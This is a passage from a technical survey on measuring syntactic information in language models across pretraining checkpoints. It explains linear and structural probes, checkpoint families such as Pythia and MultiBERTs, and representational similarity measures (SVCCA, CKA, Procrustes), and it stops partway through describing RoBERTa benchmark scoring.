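# Probing syntactic information across the pretraining checkpoints of language models

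## Language models, checkpoints and syntactic probes

A language model is a neural network that estimates which words are likely to occur in a text. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to improve the estimates. The network receives only text, with no grammar supplied, yet Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) concluded in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review of 337 articles, that trained models hold a good deal of syntactic knowledge.

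To find out when a model acquires this knowledge, researchers save copies of it at intervals during training and examine each copy. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a linguistic label, such as "noun" or "verb", from the numbers that the model computes for a word. If the probe predicts well, those numbers carry information about the label. Researchers plot the scores from successive copies as a curve, called the probe trajectory, to try to tell when the model learns syntax and perhaps when it starts to use it.

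### Pretraining and types of model

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict words in a large corpus. The parameters start at random values. The training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the actual words, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual words more probable. Each adjustment is called a step, or update. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran a million steps over 205 gigabytes of text to reproduce RoBERTa, a widely used model from 2019. This took about 15 days on eight cores of specialised hardware. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained a much smaller model, ALBERT, for the same number of steps in eight days, for around 700 dollars.

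Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector for every token, called the token's representation. In the base-size version of BERT, the 2018 model that RoBERTa and ALBERT build on, this vector is a list of 768 numbers. The representation depends on the surrounding words as well as the token, so "bank" has a different representation next to "river" than next to "loan".

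Work on how syntactic information develops during training began with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a sentence one token at a time, updating a running vector at each step. Nearly all later models are transformers, which use attention instead of a running vector. Through attention, each token's representation draws directly on the representations of other tokens, near or far, in proportions that the model computes for each pair.

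Transformers also differ in what they learn to predict. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are masked language models, which learn during pretraining to predict hidden words from the context on both sides. Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI built for studies of training, is autoregressive, so it predicts the next word from the preceding ones. LSTM language models usually do the same. In "The old chef bought fresh bread", an autoregressive model computes its representation of "chef" before it processes "bought", so that representation cannot encode that the chef did the buying. A masked model can use the whole sentence at every position. Only 13% of the articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed compare the two types, so when the curves for RoBERTa and Pythia differ, it is often hard to say whether the architecture, the corpus or the probe is responsible.

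A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters at a given training step, and it can be loaded and run as a complete model. The checkpoint at step 0 holds only random values.

### Three ways to annotate a sentence

Probes need labels from corpora that linguists have annotated, such as OntoNotes or the Penn Treebank, which includes text from the *Wall Street Journal*. The model never receives these annotations during pretraining. Three kinds of annotation recur in the checkpoint studies, and the sentence about the chef can illustrate all three.

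Part-of-speech tags give each word a category. Dependency annotation links each word to its head, the word it depends on, and names the relation.

| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | chef | determiner |
| old | adjective | chef | modifier |
| chef | noun | bought | subject |
| bought | verb | none | root of the sentence |
| fresh | adjective | bread | modifier |
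| bread | noun | bought | object |

Each link between a word and its head is a dependency arc, and the arcs together form a tree with "bought" at the top. Constituency annotation groups words into phrases inside larger phrases. Here "The old chef" is a noun phrase, "fresh bread" is another, "bought fresh bread" is a verb phrase, and the first noun phrase and the verb phrase together make up the sentence:

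[S [NP The old chef] [VP bought [NP fresh bread]]]

The two kinds of tree overlap a good deal, but constituency trees are finer. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, compared the word groups that each formalism marks off in the Penn Treebank. They found that 97% of the groups in the dependency trees also occur in the constituency trees, but only 54% of the groups in the constituency trees occur in the dependency trees. The verb phrase in the example, "bought fresh bread", is a group only in the constituency tree. A dependency tree forms each group from a word and everything below it, so the group formed from "bought" is the entire sentence.

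The size of the label set affects how hard a task is. Chiang and colleagues used 48 part-of-speech labels and 30 constituent labels from OntoNotes. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses a dependency version of the Penn Treebank with 42 relations. A score of 80% therefore means different things on different tasks, and it is easier to compare the shapes of their curves than the heights.

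### The linear probe

A researcher first loads a checkpoint and freezes its parameters. The researcher then runs annotated sentences through the model and stores each word's representation with its label. When the model splits a word into several tokens, researchers usually average the token vectors. Studies differ in which layers they use. Chiang and colleagues probe one layer at a time, whereas Liu and colleagues give the probe a weighted sum of all layers and train the weights together with the probe.

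The probe comes next. For a representation $h$, a linear probe computes the probability of label $k$ as

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

where each label has its own vector of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$. Training adjusts these weights and constants until the correct labels get high probability. Because the formula only multiplies and adds before it compares the labels, the boundary between any two labels is flat. The probe can separate nouns from verbs if some flat surface in the space of representations has the nouns on one side and the verbs on the other, and it fails if the boundary would have to bend. It is also small. The part-of-speech probe for ALBERT has about 38,000 parameters, against 12 million in the model.

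Dependencies and constituents involve more than one word, so the probe's input must cover a pair or a phrase. For dependencies, Liu and colleagues give the probe a pair of words, and it predicts whether an arc joins them or which relation the arc carries. For constituents, the probe of Arps and colleagues predicts the label of the smallest phrase that contains both words. The label is NP for "The" and "chef", VP for "bought" and "bread", and S for "chef" and "bread". They concatenate the two word vectors because averaging them gave clearly worse results. Chiang and colleagues instead average the vectors of the words in a phrase. Several small differences like this make absolute scores hard to compare between studies.

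The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not used to train it. The ALBERT study used 116,000 annotated examples for training, 16,000 for development and 12,000 for testing. The score is either accuracy or F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the probe finds.

The whole procedure has to be repeated with a new probe at each checkpoint, since the directions that separate nouns from verbs may have moved since the last one. In *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, Gjinika, Arici and colleagues note that a model with $L$ layers and $J$ checkpoints requires $J \times L$ rounds of probing per task. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters has 24 layers and 154 checkpoints, so it takes 3,696 rounds to get one trajectory per layer for one task.

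### The structural probe

A classifier that labels pairs of words can show that single arcs are decodable, meaning that a probe can read them from the representations, but not whether the representations hold the whole tree at once. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe to test for the whole tree. It uses the distance between two words in a dependency tree, which is the number of arcs on the path between them. In the example, "chef" and "bread" are two arcs apart, by way of "bought", and "old" and "fresh" are four apart. These distances contain the same information as the tree without its arrows and labels. Words at distance 1 are joined by an arc, and *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) includes a proof that each set of distances corresponds to exactly one such tree.

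Distance in the tree can differ sharply from distance in the text. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". Here "store" comes right before "was" but is four arcs away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one arc away. The chef is out of food, and a model that tracks this should continue the story better.

The structural probe looks for a way of viewing the representations in which distances between vectors match distances in the tree. Its only parameters are a matrix $B$, which maps each representation into a new and usually smaller space. The squared distance between two words in that space is

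$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

and training chooses $B$ to bring this as close as possible to the tree distance $d_T$, over all pairs of words in all training sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the sentences and $|s_\ell|$ is the length of sentence $\ell$. Dividing by the squared length keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

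Hewitt and Manning report only that squared distance worked better in practice than ordinary distance, but geometry offers a reason. Suppose a verb has three neighbours in the tree. Each is at distance 1 from the verb and distance 2 from the other two. Ordinary distances cannot reproduce this, because the verb would have to lie exactly midway between every pair of neighbours. Squared distances avoid the problem because, if each arc has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of arcs on the path between them.

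The recovered tree for a test sentence is the one that connects all its words with the smallest total predicted distance (a minimum spanning tree), and its score is the share of its connections that are true arcs. On the Penn Treebank, the best layer of BERT-large recovered 82.5% of the arcs, the best layer of BERT-base 79.8%, and ELMo, an earlier model made of LSTMs, 77.0%. Linking each word to the next one, without any model, gets 48.9% right, and a randomly initialised LSTM layer on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors reaches 59.8%. A structural-probe curve across training checkpoints would therefore probably start well above zero, and only the rise above that starting level would count as learning.

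Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of dimensions of the new space. The probe did not improve beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although the original representations have 768 or 1,024, so syntactic distances occupy a modest part of the representations. A second version of the probe matches the squared length of a word's vector to the word's depth in the tree. This identifies the main verb or other root and the direction of each arc, but not the type of relation. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) addresses this limitation with a probe meant to capture type and direction as well as distance.

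The 2026 study of linear distance still uses the structural probe, fitting it with 64 dimensions at each "residual stream checkpoint", meaning a position between the layers of one finished model, not a saved training step.

### Which checkpoints exist

Few research groups can afford to pretrain a model many times, so much of the work relies on a handful of released families. For BERT-style models, *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides 25 copies of BERT trained with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. For autoregressive models, the standard source is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and come in two versions, one trained on the original corpus and one on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each version,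 all sizes saw the same text in the same order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds for each of five small sizes.

| Family | Type | Training length | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, Chiang and colleagues | masked | 1,000,000 steps | about 1,000, or one every 1,000 steps |
| Reproduced RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues | masked | 1,000,000 steps | about 62: every 20,000 steps, more often in the first 12,800 |
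| MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues | masked | 2,000,000 steps | 28, for 5 of the 25 runs: every 20,000 steps to 200,000, then every 100,000 |
| Pythia, Biderman and colleagues | autoregressive | 143,000 steps | 154: step 0, powers of two from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues | autoregressive | 143,000 steps | 154, on the Pythia schedule |

Step counts from different model families are not directly comparable because the number of tokens per step differs. A Pythia step processes 2,097,152 tokens. The reproduced RoBERTa took 360,851 steps to go once through 46 billion tokens, or about 127,000 tokens per step, so one Pythia step covers about as much text as sixteen RoBERTa steps. An interval of 20,000 RoBERTa steps (about 2.5 billion tokens) is therefore similar to one of 1,000 Pythia steps (about 2.1 billion).

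The checkpoint schedules differ most early in training, when probe scores for syntax tend to rise fastest. By step 512, after about a billion tokens, Pythia has eleven checkpoints. The MultiBERTs have none between the start and step 20,000, by which point BERT has processed up to 2.6 billion tokens. Probes therefore cannot recover the order in which BERT learns things during that stretch.

### Presence, ease and use

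Researchers might use a probe trajectory to date three different events in a model's training, and they often use the same curve for all three.

A language model computes its representations from the sentence by a fixed function, so they cannot contain more information about syntax than the sentence does, a point Liu and colleagues take from earlier information-theoretic work on probing. An untrained model whose vectors still identify the words and their order may therefore already hold everything that a powerful enough classifier would need. Probing across checkpoints might show when syntactic information is present in the representations, but presence in this strict sense is less informative than it sounds.

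A trajectory might instead show when the information becomes easy to read. Liu and colleagues interpret their linear probe results this way, taking the curve to track how pretraining arranges the information so that a simple classifier can extract it. On this view, the choice of probe helps determine what the experiment measures. Van der Wal and colleagues report separate scores for how well the probe predicts the labels and how compactly it can encode them.

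A probe cannot show when the model relies on the information to make its own predictions, because the probe is a separate classifier. Part-of-speech tags could be perfectly decodable at step 5,000 while the model still predicts the next word mostly from word frequencies. Testing this requires removing or altering the information inside the model and observing whether its predictions change. Such experiments are still uncommon, with interventional methods accounting for only 19% of the work surveyed by Graichen and colleagues.

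## Comparing representations across training with SVCCA

Researchers can also follow a model's training without fitting a new probe at every checkpoint. Saphra and Lopez (2019) did this in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, which they describe as the first study of how neural language models learn over the course of training. They trained separate networks, called taggers, to predict linguistic categories such as parts of speech, then measured how closely a language model's representations resembled the taggers' at each stage of its training.

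For this they needed to measure how similar two sets of vectors are, even when the sets differ in dimension and share no axes. They chose SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues had introduced in *SVCCA* (2017), mainly to study image networks.

### How SVCCA works

To compare two layers, from one network or from two, a researcher runs the same $N$ words through both. Each layer yields a table with a row for every word and a column for every neuron, where a neuron is one of the numbers in the layer's vector. Matching the columns one by one is of little use, because the fifth neuron of one network need not represent the same thing as the fifth neuron of another. Raghu and colleagues instead treat a layer as the set of all patterns over the $N$ words that weighted sums of its neurons can produce. This fits how networks compute, because the next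 layer usually begins by multiplying the vector by a matrix. Rotating the vector and changing the matrix to undo the rotation would therefore leave the network's output the same.

SVCCA first centres each table's columns on zero and applies singular value decomposition. This re-expresses the layer along perpendicular directions, sorted by how much the words vary along them. SVCCA then keeps the fewest directions that together account for 99% of the variance and drops the rest, which Raghu and colleagues found to be mostly noise.

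Next comes canonical correlation analysis (CCA) on the two reduced tables, $X$ and $Y$. It finds a weighting $w$ of the columns of $X$ and a weighting $v$ of the columns of $Y$ whose results correlate as strongly as possible across the words:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\ Yv)$$

CCA then finds the most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and repeats this until it has as many pairs as the smaller table has dimensions. A single singular value decomposition gives all the pairs at once, because the correlations are the singular values of $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$, where the $\Sigma$ matrices hold the covariances within and between the two tables.

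The last step averages the correlations. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ directions survived the decomposition, the score is

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{\min(m_1, m_2)} \sum_i \rho_i$$

which runs from 0 for unrelated layers to 1 for layers that match up to a linear transformation.

A toy case with four words and three layers of two neurons each makes this concrete.

| Word | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 | C, neuron 1 | C, neuron 2 |
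|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| stones | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| purr | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | −1 | −1 |
| sink | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In layer A, neuron 1 separates nouns from verbs and neuron 2 separates the two words about cats from the other two. Layer B is layer A rotated by 45 degrees. Every correlation between a neuron of A and a neuron of B is 0.71 or −0.71, so the layers look only loosely related when compared neuron by neuron. But subtracting B's second neuron from its first gives 1.41, 1.41, −1.41, −1.41, which is A's noun neuron at a larger scale, and adding B's neurons gives A's other neuron at the same larger scale. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, and so is the score. Layer C has the same noun neuron as A, but its second neuron is uncorrelated with everything in A. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and the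 score is 0.5.

The decomposition matters because CCA ignores scale. If layer A had a third neuron that copied C's second neuron at a hundredth of its size (0.01, −0.01, −0.01, 0.01), CCA alone would find two perfect correlations between A and C and return a score of 1. The extra neuron accounts for about 0.005% of A's variance, so the decomposition removes it before CCA is applied, and the score stays at 0.5.

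The toy case is also flawed because it has only four words. After centring, a neuron's values over them can vary in only three independent ways. Two layers of two independent neurons each therefore span two planes in a three-dimensional space, and these always share a line. Such layers cannot score below 0.5, and two layers of three independent neurons each would always score 1. SVCCA needs many more words than neurons to avoid this problem.

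Raghu and colleagues used the score to compare each layer during training with its final state. They found that the layers nearest the input reached their final form first in image networks, and saw the same pattern in a stacked LSTM language model they trained on the Penn Treebank. Other researchers had found that lower layers tend to encode parts of speech and higher layers more contextual categories. Based on these two findings, Saphra and Lopez expected a language model to learn parts of speech before meaning or topic.

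### The language model and its taggers

Saphra and Lopez's language model starts with an embedding layer, which gives each word a vector regardless of context. Two LSTM layers then build representations from the words so far. They trained the model on lower-cased English Wikipedia after removing sentences that contained rare words, which left 227 million tokens and a vocabulary of 20,000. They trained for 50 epochs, or full passes through this text, and ran the model on test text at the end of each one. With batches of 40 sequences of 35 tokens, an epoch is about 162,000 updates, so the first measurement came after the model had already been updated that many times.

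Each tagger has an embedding layer and a single LSTM layer. Two LSTM layers would have matched the language model better, but with so little labelled text the smaller network was more accurate at topic tagging. The taggers predict the tag of the next word because the language model uses its vector at each position to predict the next word.

Saphra and Lopez used five sets of labels. Two were for parts of speech. The software library spaCy assigned the coarse set automatically, and the finer one was the Penn Treebank set, which they describe as human-annotated. Another two contained semantic tags, which split parts of speech by meaning. For example, a comma that joins items gets a different semantic tag from one that sets off an apposition. The fifth set labeled each word's topic with the name of the Wikipedia article it came from.

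| Labels | Classes | Training text | Accuracy on the next word's tag | Accuracy on the current word's tag | Accuracy after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, coarse | 17 | Wikipedia, 665,000 words | 50% | 93% | 21% |
| Parts of speech, fine | 36 | Groningen Meaning Bank, 943,000 | 51% | 95% | 14% |
| Semantic tags, coarse | 14 | Groningen Meaning Bank, 937,000 | 55% | 91% | 22% |
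| Semantic tags, fine | 67 | Groningen Meaning Bank, 937,000 | 50% | 88% | 17% |
| Topic | 100 | Wikipedia, 665,000 words | 36% | 37% | 5% |

At the end of each epoch, Saphra and Lopez ran the language model and the finished taggers over the same 191,000 tokens from 100 Wikipedia articles and computed SVCCA scores. They compared embedding layers with embedding layers and LSTM layers with LSTM layers, reasoning that layers of the same type play similar roles in their networks.

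To interpret the similarity scores, they measured a floor and a ceiling. For the floor, they retrained each tagger on randomly shuffled labels. These taggers had the same architecture and read the same text as the real ones, but their similarity to the language model could not come from the category. Their scores were still above zero, probably because the structure of the input shapes a network's representations even when the labels are random. For the ceiling, they trained a second language model on the same data from a different random start and compared the first model at each epoch with the final state of the second. The similarity never rose above about 0.64, so a score of 0.5 against a tagger is much closer to the practical maximum than it would be if scores could reach 1.

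### Part of speech early, topic late

In the LSTM layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for coarse parts of speech, and this similarity was established early in training. Scores for both kinds of semantic tag were consistently lower. Scores for topic were the lowest and took longest to stabilise. Saphra and Lopez judged this timing from the shapes of the curves, without a numerical criterion for a plateau, so their finding shows the order in which the scores stabilised but not exactly when.

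The topic score also lay below its floor, meaning that the language model resembled a tagger trained on shuffled topic labels more than it resembled the real topic tagger, although the score rose over time. Saphra and Lopez infer that the model discards the long-range context needed to identify a topic early in training and later keeps more of it. They connect this to other researchers' evidence that LSTMs retain content words such as nouns over longer stretches than function words such as "the". The low score shows that the model's vectors were arranged differently from the topic tagger's, but the model may still have had information about topic. The tagger was also a poor standard for comparison, since its accuracy was only 36%.

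The lower LSTM layer behaved differently from a simple learner, as its similarity to every tagger fell at first and then rose. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the layer starts from simple properties of words that help with any task, then loses this common basis before converging on structure that it shares with each tagger. They relate the pattern to a theory that networks first store as much of the input as they can and then compress it, though the experiment does not test that theory.

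Early in training, the embedding layers of all the networks were very similar, but the language model's embeddings became less similar to the taggers' as training went on. Since an embedding cannot reflect context, the early similarity presumably comes from easily learned facts about individual words, which the language model gradually replaces with features that help it predict words. A part-of-speech probe might well remain as accurate throughout this change.

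The lower LSTM layer unexpectedly reached its final state slightly later than the upper one, the reverse of the order Raghu and colleagues had reported for a five-layer LSTM. Saphra and Lopez attribute this to their much larger training corpus, which may let the model mostly converge within the first epochs.

Part of the ranking of categories is uncertain because the taggers did not all learn from the same text. The taggers for coarse parts of speech and for topic learned from Wikipedia articles that were also in the language model's training data, which Saphra and Lopez acknowledge may inflate the similarity. The semantic taggers learned from a different corpus, so the gap between parts of speech and semantic tags reflects both the category and the text. When Saphra and Lopez repeated the comparison on test text from the semantic taggers' own corpus, scores were generally higher and the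 curves kept their shapes. They judged the change too small to alter their conclusions. The gap between parts of speech and topic is more reliable because both taggers learned from the same articles.

In a second version of the experiment, Saphra and Lopez trained taggers to label the current word instead of the next one. The curves had similar shapes, but the coarse part-of-speech tagger became much less similar to the language model and no longer consistently ranked first. A part-of-speech tagger still ranked first, but it was now the Penn Treebank one. A network that predicts the next word's tag is, in effect, a language model with a 17-word vocabulary, so some of its similarity to a real language model probably came from the fact that both predict what comes next.

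### The case against diagnostic classifiers

Saphra and Lopez also ran the standard probing experiment on the same language model, calling their probes "diagnostic classifiers". Following earlier work on machine translation, they trained a small classifier with one non-linear step on the representations from each epoch, once to label the current word and once to label the next. The results barely changed over the 50 epochs, even though the language model's predictions improved a good deal and its representations kept moving towards their final state. Saphra and Lopez concluded that such classifiers were "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics" and used only SVCCA from then on.

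They also noted that, with enough training examples, a classifier on random word vectors can beat one on trained representations, because most words have a single usual tag and the classifier can memorise it. The classifier's architecture also affects the result. If a simple classifier fails on the embedding layer and succeeds on an LSTM layer, this doesn't show that tags depend on context, because the embedding could hold the tag in a form that only an LSTM can decode. SVCCA was also faster, taking hours where the classifiers took days, because it uses the same tagger for every epoch.

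The flat curves would show that the classifier was insensitive only if a language model that predicts words better must also hold more readable part-of-speech information. The model could equally be learning which nouns go with which verbs while its part-of-speech information stays the same. The first measurement also came after 162,000 updates, so any rise may already have ended. Later probing studies with checkpoints from the first steps onwards found that syntax scores rose steeply early in training and then plateaued, and a flat line from epoch 1 to epoch 50 would fit that pattern.

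Memorisation is another possible explanation. If the classifier could learn each word's usual tag from almost any vector, it would score well at every epoch and its scores would not show any real improvement. That is a good reason to distrust that classifier, but researchers can use smaller probes and measure how much a probe memorises with a control task that has arbitrary labels.

SVCCA has the opposite weakness, since its score can change for reasons unrelated to the category. Choosing between 17 tags depends on at most 16 directions of the tagger's final layer, but the similarity score covers every direction that the decomposition keeps, including those the tagger uses to track words and positions. A language model could therefore encode part of speech perfectly in a small subspace and still score low. The score also depends on architecture. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics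 across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that recurrent networks cluster by architecture on SVCCA scores, regardless of which of three tasks they had learned. The shuffled-label taggers hold architecture constant, so the distance between a curve and its floor is more informative than the curve itself.

Errors in the automatic spaCy tags are a smaller problem. A tagger trained on these tags learns to reproduce some of the errors, which makes it a less accurate standard of comparison but does not obviously favour one epoch over another.

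A probe tests whether a category can be decoded from a model's representations, while SVCCA tests whether those representations are structured overall like those of a network trained to predict that category. The results do not conflict if one curve stays flat while the other falls. Neither method shows whether the model uses the information. Saphra and Lopez cite translation systems that got the tense wrong even though a classifier could decode the correct tense from their representations.

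### Objections to the score itself

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) questioned using the plain average of canonical correlations to measure similarity, because it gives every pair of directions equal weight. They compared layers during training with their final state, in image networks and recurrent language models, and examined each correlation separately. Many were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that stabilised earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least stable soon stopped resembling their earlier versions. Morcos and colleagues interpreted the unstable directions as noise that the network does not need. An average that includes them underestimates similarity and can make a layer look unfinished after the part that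 matters has settled.

Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA, replaces the average with a weighted one:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j \rangle|$$

Here $h_i$ is the pattern that the $i$-th canonical direction produces over the words, $z_j$ is the pattern of neuron $j$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. Directions that account for more of the layer's activity get larger weights.

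In the same study, Morcos and colleagues trained groups of image networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. In the later layers, the networks trained on shuffled labels differed from one another as much as they differed from the networks trained on true labels. If the same is true of taggers, a floor measured with a single shuffled-label tagger might vary from one training run to the next, so it would take several runs to confirm a margin as thin as the one under the topic curve.

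Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, criticized a property that had made CCA attractive, which is that its score stays the same after any invertible linear transformation. Such transformations can stretch some directions and squeeze others as well as rotate them. Kornblith and colleagues generalized the flaw in the toy case by proving that no measure with this property can tell two full-rank layers apart when the layers have at least as many neurons as there are examples. This hardly affects Saphra and Lopez, who had 191,000 test tokens. The broader objection is that networks that start from different random parameters develop similar directions of large variance, and a measure that ignores scale misses this similarity.

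Their alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer one computes how similar every pair of words is, and then compares the two patterns of similarity. In its linear form, for centred tables $X$ and $Y$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Rotation leaves CKA unchanged, so layers A and B of the toy case still score 1. If one multiplies A's noun neuron by three and compares the result with the original A, SVCCA still gives 1 and CKA gives 0.78.

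Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different initializations and tested whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the corresponding layer. It was 9.9% of the time with SVCCA, which is close to chance, and 99.3% of the time with linear CKA. This result is often the reason people prefer CKA, but it comes from convolutional networks. On transformers trained to translate English into German, all the measures did far better than chance. SVCCA found the right layer in 76% to 90% of cases, depending on where in the layer they read the representation, and linear CKA in 74% to 96%. CKA's advantage is much smaller for language models.

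CKA also fails to detect some changes in representations. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) evaluated whether each similarity measure responds to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignores those that do not (specificity). They used BERT models trained from ten seeds. The measures included the orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older method that rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and sums the remaining squared distances.

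Projection-weighted CCA did badly on specificity. Under this measure, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of another BERT trained from a different seed than from any other layer of its own network. This may help explain why two language models with the same architecture and data reached only 0.64 in the SVCCA experiment. Part of the shortfall could be noise in minor directions, which CCA weights heavily.

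To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the directions of least variance, until the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. They measured the damage with a linear probe for the sentiment of film reviews, which had 80% accuracy before any deletion, against 50% for guessing. They then ranked many altered representations by distance and by loss of probe accuracy, and checked how well the two rankings agreed.

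| Measure | Components deleted before the change stands out | Probe accuracy at that point | Rank correlation with probe accuracy, varying layer and seed | Rank correlation with probe accuracy, varying deletion and seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.829 | 0.870 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.890 | 0.860 |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.905 | 0.751 |

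Procrustes is never far behind the best measure. CKA depends mostly on the directions of largest variance, so a network can lose a lot of useful information in the smaller ones before the score changes much. CKA's weakness is the more worrying one for tracking syntax through training, because a probe can recover syntactic distances from a modest part of the representation, which may not lie along the directions of largest variance.

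These tests do not show how well any of the measures tracks syntax. Ding and colleagues present probing accuracy as an indicator of syntactic information, but their language probes cover sentiment and whether a passage answers a question. None of the measures correlated well with performance on harder tests with unfamiliar data, such as sentences with antonyms or numbers. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, extends the approach by comparing similarity scores with differences in accuracy and by using models designed so that it is known in advance which ones should be alike.

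### Similarity over training in recent work

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) still uses SVCCA, alongside linear CKA, to compare fully trained language models. Recent work on checkpoints tends to use CKA and statistics that describe the shape of a single set of representations. The point in training at which a model appears to settle depends heavily on which of these measures one uses.

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares Pythia's checkpoints with Mamba, a family of language models without attention. On both CKA and a measure of whether words keep the same nearest neighbours, Pythia at 5,000 steps, about 4% of training, was as similar to Mamba as to its own final state. Statistics of the whole space, such as how evenly the vectors spread out in all directions, stabilised only at about 25% of training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), which compares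 dictionaries of features instead of raw vectors, finds that in three small Pythia models only the first two layers converge, and they do so in the last third of training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a three-phase pattern that recurs across layers in OLMo-2, another family with public checkpoints.

All of these studies use another model, the finished model or a geometric statistic as the reference, so their curves show when representations converge in general. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) instead uses an outside reference related to language, human brain activity. It predicts this activity from the representations of ten OLMo-2 checkpoints, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens. According to the study, the left hemisphere's advantage in these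 predictions emerges together with the model's formal linguistic competence.

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare models from different seeds as they learn formal grammars, cautions that a global similarity score cannot identify which features two models share. The same limitation applies to SVCCA. Testing whether the shared features include parts of speech or dependencies still requires annotated text, and researchers returned to probes for the larger masked language models.

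## Probe accuracy across RoBERTa and ALBERT checkpoints

Saphra and Lopez may have started measuring too late to catch the rise in syntactic information. Two later studies of masked language models went back to probes and included checkpoints from the first thousands of steps. In both, syntax scores rise steeply and then flatten, but the studies differ over what the rest of pretraining adds. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa kept acquiring facts and common sense long after its syntax scores had levelled off, while Chiang and colleagues concluded from ALBERT that neither knowledge nor performance on practical tasks generally improves with more steps.

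### Five sets of tests for RoBERTa

The official RoBERTa took 125,000 steps with 2,048 text sequences per batch. To observe training in finer detail, Liu and colleagues spread the same 256 million sequences over a million steps with smaller batches. They also chose which words to mask once, in advance, instead of on every pass, and replaced a news corpus they could not obtain with a similar one. They expected these changes to reduce accuracy slightly without altering the learning patterns.

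They then ran five published sets of tests on about 62 checkpoints.

| Set | Task | Share of training needed to reach 97% of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| LKT | A linear probe labels words and pairs of words with linguistic categories | 20% |
| BLiMP | The model gives the grammatical sentence of a minimal pair the higher score | 36% |
| LAMA | The model fills the gap in a statement of fact or common sense | more than half, for most tests |
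| CAT | The model gives the more sensible sentence the higher score | more than half, for most tests |
| oLMpics | The model picks the word that makes a comparison or inference true | no consistent pattern |

Only LKT uses a trained probe. Its tasks include part-of-speech tagging, marking the boundaries of simple phrases, and predicting dependency arcs and their labels. Because the probe's input is a weighted mix of all layers, and it relearns the weights at each checkpoint, its curve cannot show information moving from one layer to another.

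The other four sets rely on the model's own predictions. BLiMP is a benchmark of English minimal pairs, meaning pairs of sentences such as "These dogs bark" and "These dogs barks" that differ in one detail that makes one of them ungrammatical. A masked model does not directly assign a probability to a whole sentence, so Liu and colleagues hide each word in turn and average the results:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid s \text{ without } w_i)$$

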